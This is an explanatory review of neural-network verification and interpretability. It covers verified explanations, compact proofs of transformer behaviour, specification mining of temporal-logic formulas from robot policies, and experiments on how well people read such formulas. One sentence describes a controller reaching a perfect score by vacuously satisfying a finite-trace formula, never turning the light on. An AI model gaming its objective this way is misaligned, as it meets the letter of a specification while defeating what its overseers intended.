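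In ordinary networks, these maps included many background pixels. Adversarial training removed some of them, and certified training removed most of them but also some pixels of the object. The researchers judged by eye that a method combining adversarial and certified training gave the most sensible maps. They had downloaded networks of different sizes from several projects, so the networks differed in more than their training method.

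The number of units a proof needs shows no consistent pattern either. For handwritten digits, proofs needed an average of 2.2 units in the ordinary network, 5.6 in the adversarially trained one and 5.8 in the one with certified training. For small colour photographs, the averages were 10.4, 8.0 and 5.3.

### Which inputs fix the decision?

A verified explanation is a set of inputs such that, as long as they keep their values, no change of up to ε in the other inputs can alter the network's decision. This guarantee covers larger changes than a gradient does, since a gradient describes only tiny changes around one image.

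*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) finds such a set by going through the inputs one at a time. For each input, a verifier checks whether the decision stays the same when that input and all those already allowed to vary change together. If it does, the program allows the new input to vary too. Otherwise, the input becomes part of the explanation and its value stays fixed. In the paper's example with nine inputs, the verifier finds that inputs 1, 2 and 3 can all vary. Adding input 4 allows the decision to change, so input 4 stays fixed. The same happens with inputs 5 and 8, so the explanation is inputs 4, 5 and 8. For each of these, the verifier also supplies an example in which the decision changes.

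The explanation for a handwritten 2 included dark pixels around the stroke as well as pixels in it, because making the dark pixels white could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3. An image can have more than one explanation, and the one the program finds depends on the order in which it goes through the pixels. Across a set of digits, the explanations averaged 181 of the 784 pixels when the program began with the least influential ones and 294 when it used a random order.

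Adversarial training seems to make these explanations smaller. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of a small digit classifier, with changes of up to 5 per cent per pixel. For correctly labelled digits, the average explanation had 177 pixels in the ordinary network and 128 in the adversarially trained one. These averages exclude images where even changing every pixel could not alter the label. Such images made up 4 per cent of the sample for the ordinary network and 52 per cent for the adversarially trained one. Counting them as explanations with no pixels would widen the gap to about 170 against 61.

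Wu and colleagues suggest that the adversarially trained network has learned which pixels contain the key information. That may be true, but the way an explanation is defined would by itself account for much of the reduction in size. A pixel belongs to the explanation if the verifier cannot show that it can vary without changing the classification, and in a robust network more pixels can vary this way. A classifier that calls every image a 7 has an empty explanation for every decision, which is the smallest possible, but this does not reveal how it recognises a 7. A small verified explanation narrows down which inputs matter but does not describe what the network computes from them.

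This method has been hard to apply to large networks because it runs the verifier many times. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) speeds it up by reusing work from one check to the next. On a small classifier for colour photographs, the faster version took 14 seconds per explanation, compared with 468 seconds for the original procedure.

They also tried a much larger digit classifier, with about 230,000 ReLU units, that had gone through certified training. With changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, the explanation covered 452 of the 784 pixels and took about four hours per image. The verifier had found no counterexample for any of these pixels, and they were included only because it ran out of time. De Palma and colleagues therefore propose listing such pixels separately as "unknown" and letting them vary in later checks. This cut the time to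 74 minutes and divided the explanation into 207 pixels that could change the decision and 249 unknown ones.

Certified training did not produce short explanations here, although it is meant to make verification easier. The changes were larger than the 0.2 the network was trained to resist, and there was no ordinary network of the same size for comparison. Much smaller ordinary networks had explanations of 71 to 83 pixels for changes of 0.1 and 0.2.

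### Understanding first, then a shorter proof

Verified explanations use a verifier to learn about a network. Work on compact proofs does the reverse, using knowledge of the network's mechanism to prove something about its behaviour. That knowledge comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct a network's algorithm from its weights.

Gross and colleagues trained transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and found that they use a simple mechanism. The network gives each number a share of its attention, and the share grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1. It then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their shares. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 38, 40 gets nearly 12 times as much attention as 38, so the network outputs 40.

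Running such a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves how accurate it is. Knowing the network's mechanism allows shortcuts. For instance, the researchers proved that if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the inputs made from the same numbers. Other shortcuts replace a table of weights with its main pattern and assume the worst case for the rest.

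| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| Use part of the mechanism | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2 |

Proofs that used more of the mechanism were shorter, but they guaranteed lower accuracy because the description of the mechanism does not fit the weights exactly. The small errors in different parts of the network mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up. With some cruder approximations, the guaranteed accuracy fell almost to zero. Gross and colleagues see this accumulation of errors as a main obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

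For the permutation networks, Wu and colleagues built an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly. They computed the margin by which its right answer outscores the alternatives, and how far the real network can differ from it. Where the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right. This method guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of their networks and was three times faster than running every input. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. With this method, a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false, so the strength of the guarantee is a test of the explanation.

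In both studies, people worked out the mechanism first and then used it to shorten the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly describes compact proofs as a way to assess explanations obtained by other means. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies larger, pretrained transformers, also starts with a mechanism that researchers observed on a single input, then proves that it operates on slightly altered inputs. So far, writing compact proofs has also taken a lot of human work, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls writing them by hand the key bottleneck for larger models.

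Training a network to have short proofs might make it easier to understand. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs "seem to require and provide more mechanistic understanding". For instance, a proof that ignored how one part of the network depends on the last number in the input was almost as strong, which showed them that this dependence is slight. But they also say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

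After certified training, interval bounds can quickly prove that small changes to an image won't change the network's label, even if nobody knows how the network recognises the digit. This works because the claim covers only a small cube of inputs around that image and doesn't include whether the label is right. Gross and colleagues' claim is about how often the network is right across every possible input, and they found no short proof of that kind of claim without some knowledge of the mechanism.

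A rule for a controller is somewhere in between. If interval bounds prove that the vehicle always brakes at 3 metres per second squared or more when the obstacle is close, the proof gives a range for every unit across that whole region. Those ranges are a complete record of why the rule holds, but for a network the size of the gliding drone's controller, the record is a list of 96 ranges for hidden units that have no names. The two studies of compact proofs don't show whether training for easier verification would make a mechanism easier to find, because none of their networks had been trained that way.

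### Networks made of readable parts

Engineers can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing an architecture whose parts have a meaning from the start. In a weighted-STL network, each unit calculates the robustness of one part of an STL formula. A unit in the first layer might output d − a, where d is a signal and a is a learned threshold. The next unit takes a soft minimum over time, which represents "always", and the last one combines several such results with "and". Training also sets a weight for each part. After training, an engineer can write the network out as a formula, such as "always d > 2.3, and eventually g < 0.8".

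Reading the formula here comes close to understanding the network's computation. However, the written formula presents every clause as equally important, while a clause with a very small weight may hardly affect the result. The formula can also be as hard to follow as the one Siu and colleagues quoted, and the engineer has to choose in advance which kinds of formula the network can represent.

A less restrictive design is the neural additive model, which applies a separate small network to each input and adds the results. Engineers can plot each small network as a curve. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, show that this structure also makes the smallest possible verified explanation much easier to find. After some preparation for each input, the number of verifier runs needed grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, whereas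 in an ordinary network it can grow exponentially.

Suppose a vehicle brakes whenever a total score is at least 0, and the score is now 6. Changes in distance could lower it by up to 5, and changes in speed or bearing by up to 2 each. A program that lets distance vary first has only 1 point left, so it must fix both speed and bearing. If it starts with the smallest effects, it can let speed and bearing vary together, for a loss of 4, and needs to fix only distance. Sorting the inputs from smallest effect to largest therefore gives the smallest explanation. This shortcut fails in an ordinary network, where the effect of one input can depend on the others.

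Additive models cannot represent every rule, for the same reason. Suppose the network receives as input whether an object is an obstacle or the goal, and whether it is on the left or the right. The vehicle should steer away from obstacles and towards the goal, so it must steer left for an obstacle on the right or a goal on the left, and right in the other two cases. If a positive total means "left" and a negative total means "right", the totals for the first two cases must add up to a positive number and the totals for the other two to a negative one. But both sums contain the same four terms (obstacle, goal, left and right), so they are always equal.

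People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a readable design. Bassan and colleagues give an example from a credit-scoring dataset in which one input seems to settle the decision by itself, but small changes in either of two others can reverse it. Plots of the curves can also mislead, because engineers usually draw them from sampled points and may miss a sharp dip between two samples. A verifier checks the whole curve, so it is useful even when every part of the network has a clear meaning.

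## Can a formula summarise what a trained network does?

Engineers have to choose a readable architecture before training. If they already have a trained network, they can instead look for a formula that describes its behaviour. Researchers call this specification mining. The formula might help people predict the behaviour, but it doesn't describe the internal computation, because the search uses only the network's outputs.

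### From recorded drives to a formula

Suppose the vehicle in the yard has a trained controller but no written specification. An engineer records 500 drives and writes a template with two blanks, a and b:

G₀₋₂₀ (d > a) ∧ F₀₋₂₀ (g < b)

A program then looks for values that fit the recordings. If the vehicle never came closer to the obstacle than 2.6 metres, all the drives satisfy the first part for any a below 2.6. With a = 0.1, the formula rules out very little. With a = 2.59, it is about as tight as the data allow, but a new drive is more likely to violate it. Under the same conditions, the next drive has a 1 in 501 chance of coming closer than all the previous ones.

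Most mining programs also use recordings of another controller, and search for a short formula that the first controller's drives satisfy and the other's violate. The formula they find depends heavily on the other controller. For example, "eventually at the goal" distinguishes the vehicle from one that drives at random, but not from a reckless one that also reaches the goal. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) therefore compares desirable with undesirable strategies, using formulas that can include probabilities.

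Some programs choose a formula's operators as well as its numbers. One of them, TLINet, learns the start and end of each time window and a probability for each choice between "always" and "eventually", according to *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026).

DeCastro and colleagues used fixed templates for their 2020 driver model, which represents driving style with two numbers. One template describes severe encounters with the car behind, and the other describes benign ones. In a severe encounter, the gap is small, the front car is much slower than the rear car, and the front car brakes hard, each at some moment. In a benign one, the gap, the relative speed and the front car's acceleration always stay above their thresholds. A program learned the thresholds from the data, then converted the two style numbers into two new ones.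 An engineer can adjust the first new number to move from benign to severe encounters.

The learned thresholds show why people have to read a mined formula closely. A gap counts as small if it is at most 91.36, presumably in metres, as it is for most cars following each other. The benign template requires a gap of at least −3.75, so even a front car slightly behind the rear one would satisfy it. The distance clauses therefore exclude very little, and the two formulas differ mainly in braking and speed. DeCastro and colleagues also warn that the dial is valid only near their training data.

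### Weighted formulas for robot policies

Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, present a mining method called TLNet. It looks for formulas of the form "eventually (task) and always (constraint)". Each part combines simple conditions, such as "the robot is close to the goal", and gives each condition a weight for its importance. The engineer chooses the conditions and their thresholds in advance. The method then has four steps:

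1. **Sample.** Run the trained policy 500 times and a policy that moves at random 500 times. Set aside a fifth of the runs for testing.
2. **Filter.** For each condition, find the share of runs in which it is always, sometimes or never true. Discard the condition if these shares are almost the same for both policies (a cosine similarity of at least 0.99).
3. **Train.** Feed the STL robustness of each remaining condition, at every time step, into a weighted-STL network. Its output r is the score of the whole formula. The loss is exp(−r) for a run of the trained policy and exp(r) for a random run, so training raises the score of the first group and lowers that of the second. Two penalties discourage the network from using the same condition in several places.
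4. **Prune.** Remove the smallest weight, rescale the others and train again. Repeat this for 20 to 34 rounds, or until the task or the constraint has only one weight left.

For example, suppose "near the obstacle" is true at some moment in 10 per cent of the trained policy's runs and 60 per cent of the random runs. The similarity is then 0.64, so the condition stays.

Yuasa and colleagues compared TLNet with three other methods in three simulated environments: a capture-the-flag game on a grid, a robot arm that pushes a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle, and a wheeled robot that must reach a goal while avoiding a chaser. Of the other methods, NN-TLI removes weights that don't affect accuracy, STONE keeps only the three or five largest weights, and the third builds an unweighted formula from a decision tree. They ran each method ten times on every policy.

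They measured fidelity by accuracy, the share of test runs that the formula assigns to the right policy. Conciseness is higher when the formula has fewer conditions, and a missing task or constraint scores zero. Consistency is the share of the ten formulas for the same policy that match the most common version, divided by the number of different versions. If seven match and the other three share a second version, consistency is 0.7 ÷ 2 = 0.35. They calculated consistency separately for the task and the constraint, then averaged the two. The table gives the results for the block-pushing arm.

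| Method | Most common formula | Accuracy | Conciseness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLNet | eventually block at target, and always (grip at block or block at target) | 0.99 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| NN-TLI | eventually (block at target, and (block at target or obstacle dropped)), and always block not dropped | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| STONE | always block at target | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Decision tree | always grip not at obstacle | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

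TLNet's formula is the most sensible summary of the task, but accuracy alone would not have distinguished it from the others. All four formulas are at least 97 per cent accurate, even though they describe quite different behaviour, because a trained arm differs from a random one in many ways. In one version of capture-the-flag, the decision tree's formula, "always away from the red flag and in blue territory", was 95 per cent accurate, although the trained agent's aim is to capture the red flag. That formula seems to describe the random agent.

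STONE's formula cannot be literally true, since the arm has to push the block to the target first. It can still classify runs well because these methods use a soft version of "always". Suppose a condition scores 0.5 at 99 of 100 moments and −1, the lowest possible score, at the remaining one. The STL robustness of "always" is then −1, but the soft version gives about +0.25 with the settings used in these experiments. A reader may therefore take "always" in one of these formulas as a guarantee, even though the sampled runs themselves violate it.

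TLNet missed the constraint that the grip must not touch the obstacle. Yuasa and colleagues think that contact was too rare in the samples. That could explain the omission, because if the trained arm never touches the obstacle, their filter discards the constraint unless the random arm makes contact in more than about 12 per cent of runs. However, the decision tree reached 99 per cent accuracy with this constraint alone, which would be impossible if contact were rare in both groups. The tree may have used a different distance.

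In capture-the-flag, TLNet's most common formula always had the right task, "eventually reach the red flag". The constraint was less stable, and consistency ranged from 0.27 to 0.68. The condition "red agent not at the blue flag" had a weight of 0.70 against an opponent that always goes for the blue flag and 0.56 against one that sometimes fights instead. Yuasa and colleagues interpret the lower weight as a sign that the agent defends less. They do not report how much the weights vary between runs on the same policy, so it is hard to tell whether the difference is meaningful.

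Besides shortening the formula, pruning raised accuracy from 0.78 to 0.95 in the one game where the researchers removed each step in turn. They also replaced the random policy with one that takes the trained policy's least likely actions, and the scores barely changed. Neither the random policy nor its replacement is competent, so the experiments don't show whether TLNet can distinguish a careful robot from a reckless one.

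A fourth score, strictness, is higher for formulas that use "and" and lower for those that use "or". It ignores thresholds, so "always d > 0.1" and "always d > 2.6" get the same score, although the second is much tighter. A computer calculates all four scores without input from readers, and the paper leaves user studies to future work.

### Testing a formula by training on it

A formula made of many conditions joined by "or" fits almost any set of trajectories. Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call such formulas "catch-all" explanations. To avoid them, they train a new policy on each candidate formula and check whether it chooses the same actions as the original. A policy can satisfy a catch-all formula in many ways, so one trained on it will probably act differently from the original.

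The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two policies give every action the same probability. States where the original policy strongly prefers one action count for more. The search starts from a random LTL formula and makes one change at a time, such as negating a condition or moving it from the task to the constraint. It keeps the change that brings the new policy closest to the original. After several searches, the formula with the lowest divergence is the final answer.

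The researchers had trained most of the original policies on a known formula, so they could check whether the search recovered it:

| Task | Possible formulas | Searches that found the training formula |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 640 | 2 of 10 |
| Parking a car | 96 | 3 of 8 |
| Robot navigation | 96 | 6 of 8 |

The training formula had the lowest divergence in all three tasks, so the final answer was right each time, even though most searches failed in the first two tasks. But the test was fairly easy, because every condition available to the search appeared in the training formula, and the search considered only formulas of the same general shape. For parking and navigation, the training formula's divergence was 0.00, while those of the other formulas were a few ten-thousandths. Two networks trained independently on the same formula would normally differ a little, so the search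 may have repeated the original training run exactly.

The results were much less clear for a navigation policy trained on an ordinary reward. The best formula was "eventually at the goal or not touching the vase, and never in a hazard". Its first part is true as soon as the robot is not touching the vase, normally at the start. The next formula, "eventually not at the goal, and never in a hazard and touching the vase at once", is also almost trivial. Another was "eventually at the goal or in a hazard, and never touching the vase". The divergences of the three formulas were 3.0501 × 10⁻⁴, 3.0504 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.0508 × 10⁻⁴, which gave almost no basis for choosing between them.

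Yuasa and colleagues defend the first formula. The policy reached the goal only about 60 per cent of the time and sometimes hit the vase, and the search had to place the vase condition somewhere in the formula because it must use every condition. This explains why the clause is there, but a reader still learns nothing from it. The method also needs a new training run for every candidate formula, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

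### Formulas that fail elsewhere or say nothing

Suppose the mined formula for the vehicle is "always more than 2 metres from the obstacle", and all 500 recorded drives satisfy it. If the engineer had chosen the formula beforehand, the drives would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.6 per cent of drives under the same conditions violate it. But the program chose the formula to fit these drives, so the engineer needs new drives to support that figure. Even then, the figure applies only to similar conditions. If every recorded drive began at least 10 metres from the obstacle, the vehicle might hit it when starting at full speed from 4 metres away.

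At the other extreme, a formula can be useless because it rules out nothing that the vehicle could physically do. In a yard 100 metres across, for example, "always within 200 metres of the goal" holds on every possible drive. This formula is short, perfectly consistent and certain to pass verification, but it would also be true of a vehicle with no controller.

In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested mined formulas on naval recordings and on a robot arm that places a block in a basket. Formulas mined under one set of conditions classified trajectories less accurately under another, but adjusting them with a small amount of data from the new conditions recovered much of the loss. The method also uses conformal prediction, which sets a cut-off on the robustness score using labelled examples held back from training. When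 the score is not clear enough, the method can return both labels or neither. If the difference between the conditions is known exactly, the returned labels include the correct one at least as often as the engineer requires, say 95 per cent of the time, but in practice the method has to estimate that difference. The guarantee is about how the formula labels trajectories, so it does not mean that the robot will satisfy the formula 95 per cent of the time.

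*Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) uses a more demanding test by building a controller from the mined formula and running it in configurations that did not appear in the recordings. If the controller succeeds, the formula captures enough of the task to be useful there, but the network that produced the recordings might still fail in the same configurations. To check the network, an engineer has to run it there or use a verifier to try to prove that it satisfies the formula.

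### If mining recovers the training formula

Suppose an engineer trains the vehicle to avoid the obstacle and reach the goal, and a mining program with no access to this requirement returns the same requirement as a formula. This is evidence that the sampled drives have the features named in the formula, and that these features distinguish them from the alternatives. The evidence is stronger if the program had many irrelevant conditions to choose from and the alternatives included competent controllers.

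Recovering the formula from a network's behaviour doesn't show that training on the formula produced that behaviour. Bacchiani points out that an ordinary task reward may already lead to a policy that satisfies the specification. TLNet found "eventually reach the red flag" in policies trained on hand-written points, with no formula involved. To attribute the behaviour to training on the formula, the engineer would also have to mine a formula from the behaviour of a vehicle trained without it and get a different result. Recovering the formula also doesn't show how the network works internally.

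Failure to recover the training formula doesn't show that training failed either. On Bacchiani's frozen lake, if the agent always takes the route that avoids "act", a program that prefers short, strict formulas should return "never enter act". That formula describes the agent's behaviour better than the training formula does, but it omits the requirement to reset.

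## Can people read a specification and tell what the system will do?

Engineers can write a formula before training or mine one from a trained network's behaviour, but either kind helps people only if they can work out what it allows. Few researchers have tested whether they can. In the experiments closest to real validation, people made many mistakes when judging whether a formula guarantees success. They did much better when they only had to match a formula to a description or a single run.

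### How a careful reader goes wrong

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested people on a simple game. A robot moves around a grid and wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a stationary opponent. Participants saw the starting positions and an STL formula whose only temporal operators were "always" and "eventually". The formula is valid if the robot wins on every path that satisfies it.

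For example, suppose the grid is nine squares wide and nine high. The robot starts in column 1, row 1, the opponent stands in column 5, row 1, and the goal is in column 9, row 1. The robot moves one square per step, and the formula is

F₀₋₁₀ (row ≥ 4) ∧ F₀₋₃₀ (column = 9 ∧ row = 1)

In English, the robot is in row 4 or higher at some moment in the first 10 steps, and at the goal at some moment in the first 30.

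A reader will probably picture the robot climbing to row 4, crossing well above the opponent and coming down to the goal. This path takes 14 steps, satisfies the formula and wins the game, so the reader answers "valid".

But the formula only requires the robot to visit row 4, not to stay there while it passes the opponent, so the robot can climb to row 4, come back down to row 2 and then cross. At step 9 it is directly above the opponent, one space away, and has lost. If it carries on to the goal, it still satisfies both parts of the formula and also arrives at step 14.

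This reader may have understood every symbol. The mistake was to stop after finding a path that works, when the question calls for a search for a path that satisfies the formula and loses. Replacing the first part of the formula with

G₀₋₃₀ (row ≥ 3 ∨ column ≤ 3 ∨ column ≥ 7)

makes the formula valid, because the robot then stays at least two spaces from the opponent. It also makes the formula harder to read.

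A formula can also fail because no path satisfies it. If the first time window in the original formula ran from 0 to 2, the robot could not comply, because climbing three rows takes three steps.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2023. They had reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 and found that none had tested its claim of interpretability on people. Three of the papers cited social science research to support their claims, but none used that research in its method.

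In their own experiment, 62 adults judged formulas for a game of capture the flag, in which the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players. Most participants were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also recruited from formal methods research groups. After an introduction and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. They could answer that the formula was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or that it was invalid because blue could satisfy it and still lose. They also rated their confidence in each answer. Each correct answer earned 67 cents, and the best scorer won another 25 dollars.

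The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33 per cent, but half of the cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would give about 50 per cent.

Participants were right far more often than wrong when the formula was valid, but the reverse was true when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is. They suggest that people stopped once they had found a single winning plan, like the reader in the example above. In a safety review, this mistake is more dangerous than rejecting a valid specification, because the reviewer approves a specification that permits an accident.

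Some of the difference may come from the answer options. A participant who realised that a formula was invalid could still lose the point by choosing the wrong reason, whereas there was only one option for "valid".

The researchers showed participants the formulas as raw STL, as indented English text with one statement per line, and as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English text, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty. The formula's complexity had no significant effect either, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on complex ones. All the formulas were fairly short (17 to 49 symbols), so the results may not apply to longer specifications.

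Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (rank correlation 0.28), but scores varied a good deal even among the 13 who rated themselves as familiar. These 13 were also very confident, and no more so when they were right than when they were wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident in their correct answers, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. A reviewer's confidence would therefore have been almost no help in deciding which judgements to double-check.

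### Asking people to show their work

If people make mistakes because they consider too few paths, making them draw some might help. Hurley and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 55 adults, again mostly from the general public. Four thought aloud for a separate analysis, and the researchers divided the rest into three groups. For each of ten formulas, everyone judged whether the robot would always win or could lose.

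The control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". Members of the other two groups had to draw three winning paths that satisfied the formula before they could answer "valid", or one losing path that satisfied it before they could answer "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked each path and rejected any that broke the formula. A participant who failed three times in a row could give up on the question and guess, but the researchers counted those guesses as wrong.

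| Group | Correct answers, per cent | Standard deviation | Average time, minutes | Gave up on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62 | 13 | 20 | 4 of 17 |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66 | 16 | 36 | 3 of 18 |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67 | 16 | 40 | 1 of 16 |

The scores leave out the eight people who gave up on the task. All three groups did better than chance (50 per cent), but the differences between them were not significant. (The paper's F statistic and p-value don't match each other, but neither would indicate a significant difference.) With about 14 people left in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It does show that drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent without producing a large improvement.

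The paths participants drew help explain why. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths broke the formula, although participants were told to draw only paths that satisfied it. Some paths missed a time limit by one step, while others left whole parts of the formula unsatisfied. When the formula was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn paths that satisfied it. Those who were wrong had found winning paths and concluded that all paths win. Some of those who were right had supported their answer with a losing path that the formula forbids, so the group's 66 per cent probably overstates how well its members understood the formulas.

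One participant described a better strategy of imagining that the robot "was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged", then checking whether the formula would stop it. Programs search for counterexamples in the same way. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for counterexamples, and recruiting lawyers or auditors, who do this for a living.

The experiment gave less evidence for the affirmation bias. Whether a formula was valid had no significant effect on how often people judged it correctly. That may be because two of the three groups had to draw three paths to answer "valid" but only one to answer "invalid", which would discourage people from approving a formula too quickly. Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect this time either, but only seven participants rated themselves above the middle of the scale. As in 2023, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy,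 since no group was significantly more confident in its correct answers.

The overall score of 65 per cent looks much better than the 45 per cent from 2023, but the two cannot be compared directly, because guessing gives 50 per cent with two answers and 33 per cent with three. A rough correction is to ask how far people got from guessing towards a perfect score:

- 2023: (45 − 33) ÷ (100 − 33) = 18 per cent of the way
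- 2024: (65 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 30 per cent of the way

The 2023 and 2024 results are hard to compare. Participants in the 2023 study had to identify invalid formulas and explain why they were invalid. The 2024 study used longer formulas, with 43 to 97 symbols, but its score excludes participants who gave up. Neither result would be acceptable for approving a safety-critical system.

### What students and researchers get wrong

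These participants may have struggled with the logic, with considering every path, or with both. Studies of people trained in LTL help separate the two, because most of the questions in those studies are about a single short formula.

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested university students and 29 researchers who had worked with LTL before. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk, and neither the roboticist nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed. A follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), added more students and 24 people from a specialist symposium and its attendees' research groups. It covered both LTL and its version for finite runs. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. The questions differed between surveys,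 so small differences between rows mean little.

| Group | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 23 | 47 |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15 | 28 |
| Logic students, 2022 | 24 | 47 |
| Engineering students before any lecture on LTL | 48 | 66 |
| The same course after one lecture | 39 | 63 |
| Students on a specialist course, 2023 | 16 | 21 |
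| Students on the same course, 2024 | 16 | 25 |
| Symposium group, 2023 | 20 | 34 |

The symposium group did no better than the students on the specialist course. Many of its members answered under time pressure, and the students had just had lectures on the subject. Still, people who use these logics professionally misdescribed about one formula in six, and about one in three of the formulas they wrote were wrong.

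Participants in both studies also judged whether a given run satisfies a given formula, which was easier. In the 2022 paper, 64 of the 513 answers from the 2021 class and 4 of the 116 from the researchers had an identifiable error. Trained people can usually check one run against one short formula, so the difficulty in the grid games probably comes largely from having to consider all the runs at once.

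The errors fall into recurring types, and several concern "until". *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule "no cookie until homework is done". Half of the 2021 class missed that LTL's "until" also requires the second condition, here finishing the homework, to happen at some point. Others wrongly thought that the first condition has to stop holding when the second begins, so the child would have to eat the cookie as soon as the homework is done.

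Another common error appears when people write a formula for "the red light is on exactly once". Many wrote

F (red ∧ X G ¬red)

or "at some moment red is on, and from the next moment it is off for good". This allows the light to go on and off many times before the final flash. People seem to read "eventually" as "the first time that". Four researchers made this kind of mistake in the 2022 study, which also found the same assumption in a recent robotics paper. An engineer who trained a robot to visit a room exactly once with this formula could get a robot that visits it repeatedly, and a verifier would report that it satisfies the specification.

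People also leave out "always", so a rule that should hold throughout a run applies only to its first moment. This was the most common error when people translated English into LTL in the 2022 study.

Moving to finite runs creates further problems, and these matter for training because simulated runs have an end. Consider

G (red → X (¬red ∧ X red))

or "whenever red is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that". On an endless run, a light that blinks forever satisfies this formula. On a finite run, every flash requires another one two steps later, so the run always ends before the requirement is met. The only way to satisfy the formula is never to turn the light on. Several respondents missed this, and one thought the run simply needed at least three steps. A controller trained on this formula with finite runs could reach a perfect score by keeping the light off,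 which is vacuous satisfaction of a rule that most readers would take as an instruction to blink.

Similar findings go back to the 1990s, when Rick Vinter and colleagues studied computer scientists trained in Z, a formal language for describing software. According to Siu and colleagues, these experts often used the shortcuts people use in everyday language instead of reasoning logically about the specifications. For example, they treated a rule as relevant to a case because the two shared words, even when the rule did not apply. They also reasoned less formally when the symbols referred to real things, and they were biased towards judging specifications valid. Years of experience predicted accuracy best. Short courses helped people to read the notation but not to interpret it correctly.

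In a 2014 study, students on a specification course correctly answered 89 per cent of questions about Z symbols, 79 per cent of those about logical implications and 63 per cent of those about incomplete operations. The study is sometimes presented as evidence against Vinter's findings, but its students, like the people in the other studies, did worse as the questions moved from recognising notation to working out its consequences.

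Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the single-run questions from *Little Tricky Logic*. People were right significantly more often than wrong in every case but one, which was among the runs that violated the formula. This fits the affirmation bias, although the effect is weaker than in the capture-the-flag experiment.

### A more favourable result with menus

People may do better if they never have to read the logic. They can instead fill in the blanks in sentence templates, such as "A always leads to B", and let software produce the formula. In an experiment with 215 participants, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues found that people wrote more correct specifications with templates than with LTL.

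Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, used the same idea to let people ask questions about a trained agent. The agent was a neural network that drove a simulated car on a motorway with four lanes. The user chooses from menus how a video clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. For example, the car might start in lane 1 behind another car, end in lane 4, and stop being behind a car somewhere along the way. The software turns this into a formula in LTL for finite runs:

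lane 1 ∧ behind ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane 4

In a finite clip, "F G lane 4" means only that the car is in lane 4 in the last frame. The software searches a library of recorded drives and plays clips that satisfy the formula. The menus allow about 30,000 queries.

Amitai and colleagues tested the system on 40 people recruited online, and excluded two who finished suspiciously fast. After about ten minutes of training, with quizzes they had to pass, participants answered six questions with four options each. In each question, they chose the query that matched a clip, the query that matched a description, or the description that matched a query. About 90 per cent of participants answered correctly on four of the questions. Fewer did so on the other two, but still more than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

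This shows that people with no training in logic can use a small part of temporal logic correctly when an interface hides the notation. But the task was much easier than judging whether a specification is valid. Each question was about one clip or one sentence, and every option was visible, so nobody had to think of a counterexample. Nearly all the wrong answers came from confusing being behind a car with being in front of one, or from misunderstanding or ignoring the part of the query about what happens between the start and the end. That part describes change over time, which is the main reason to use temporal logic.

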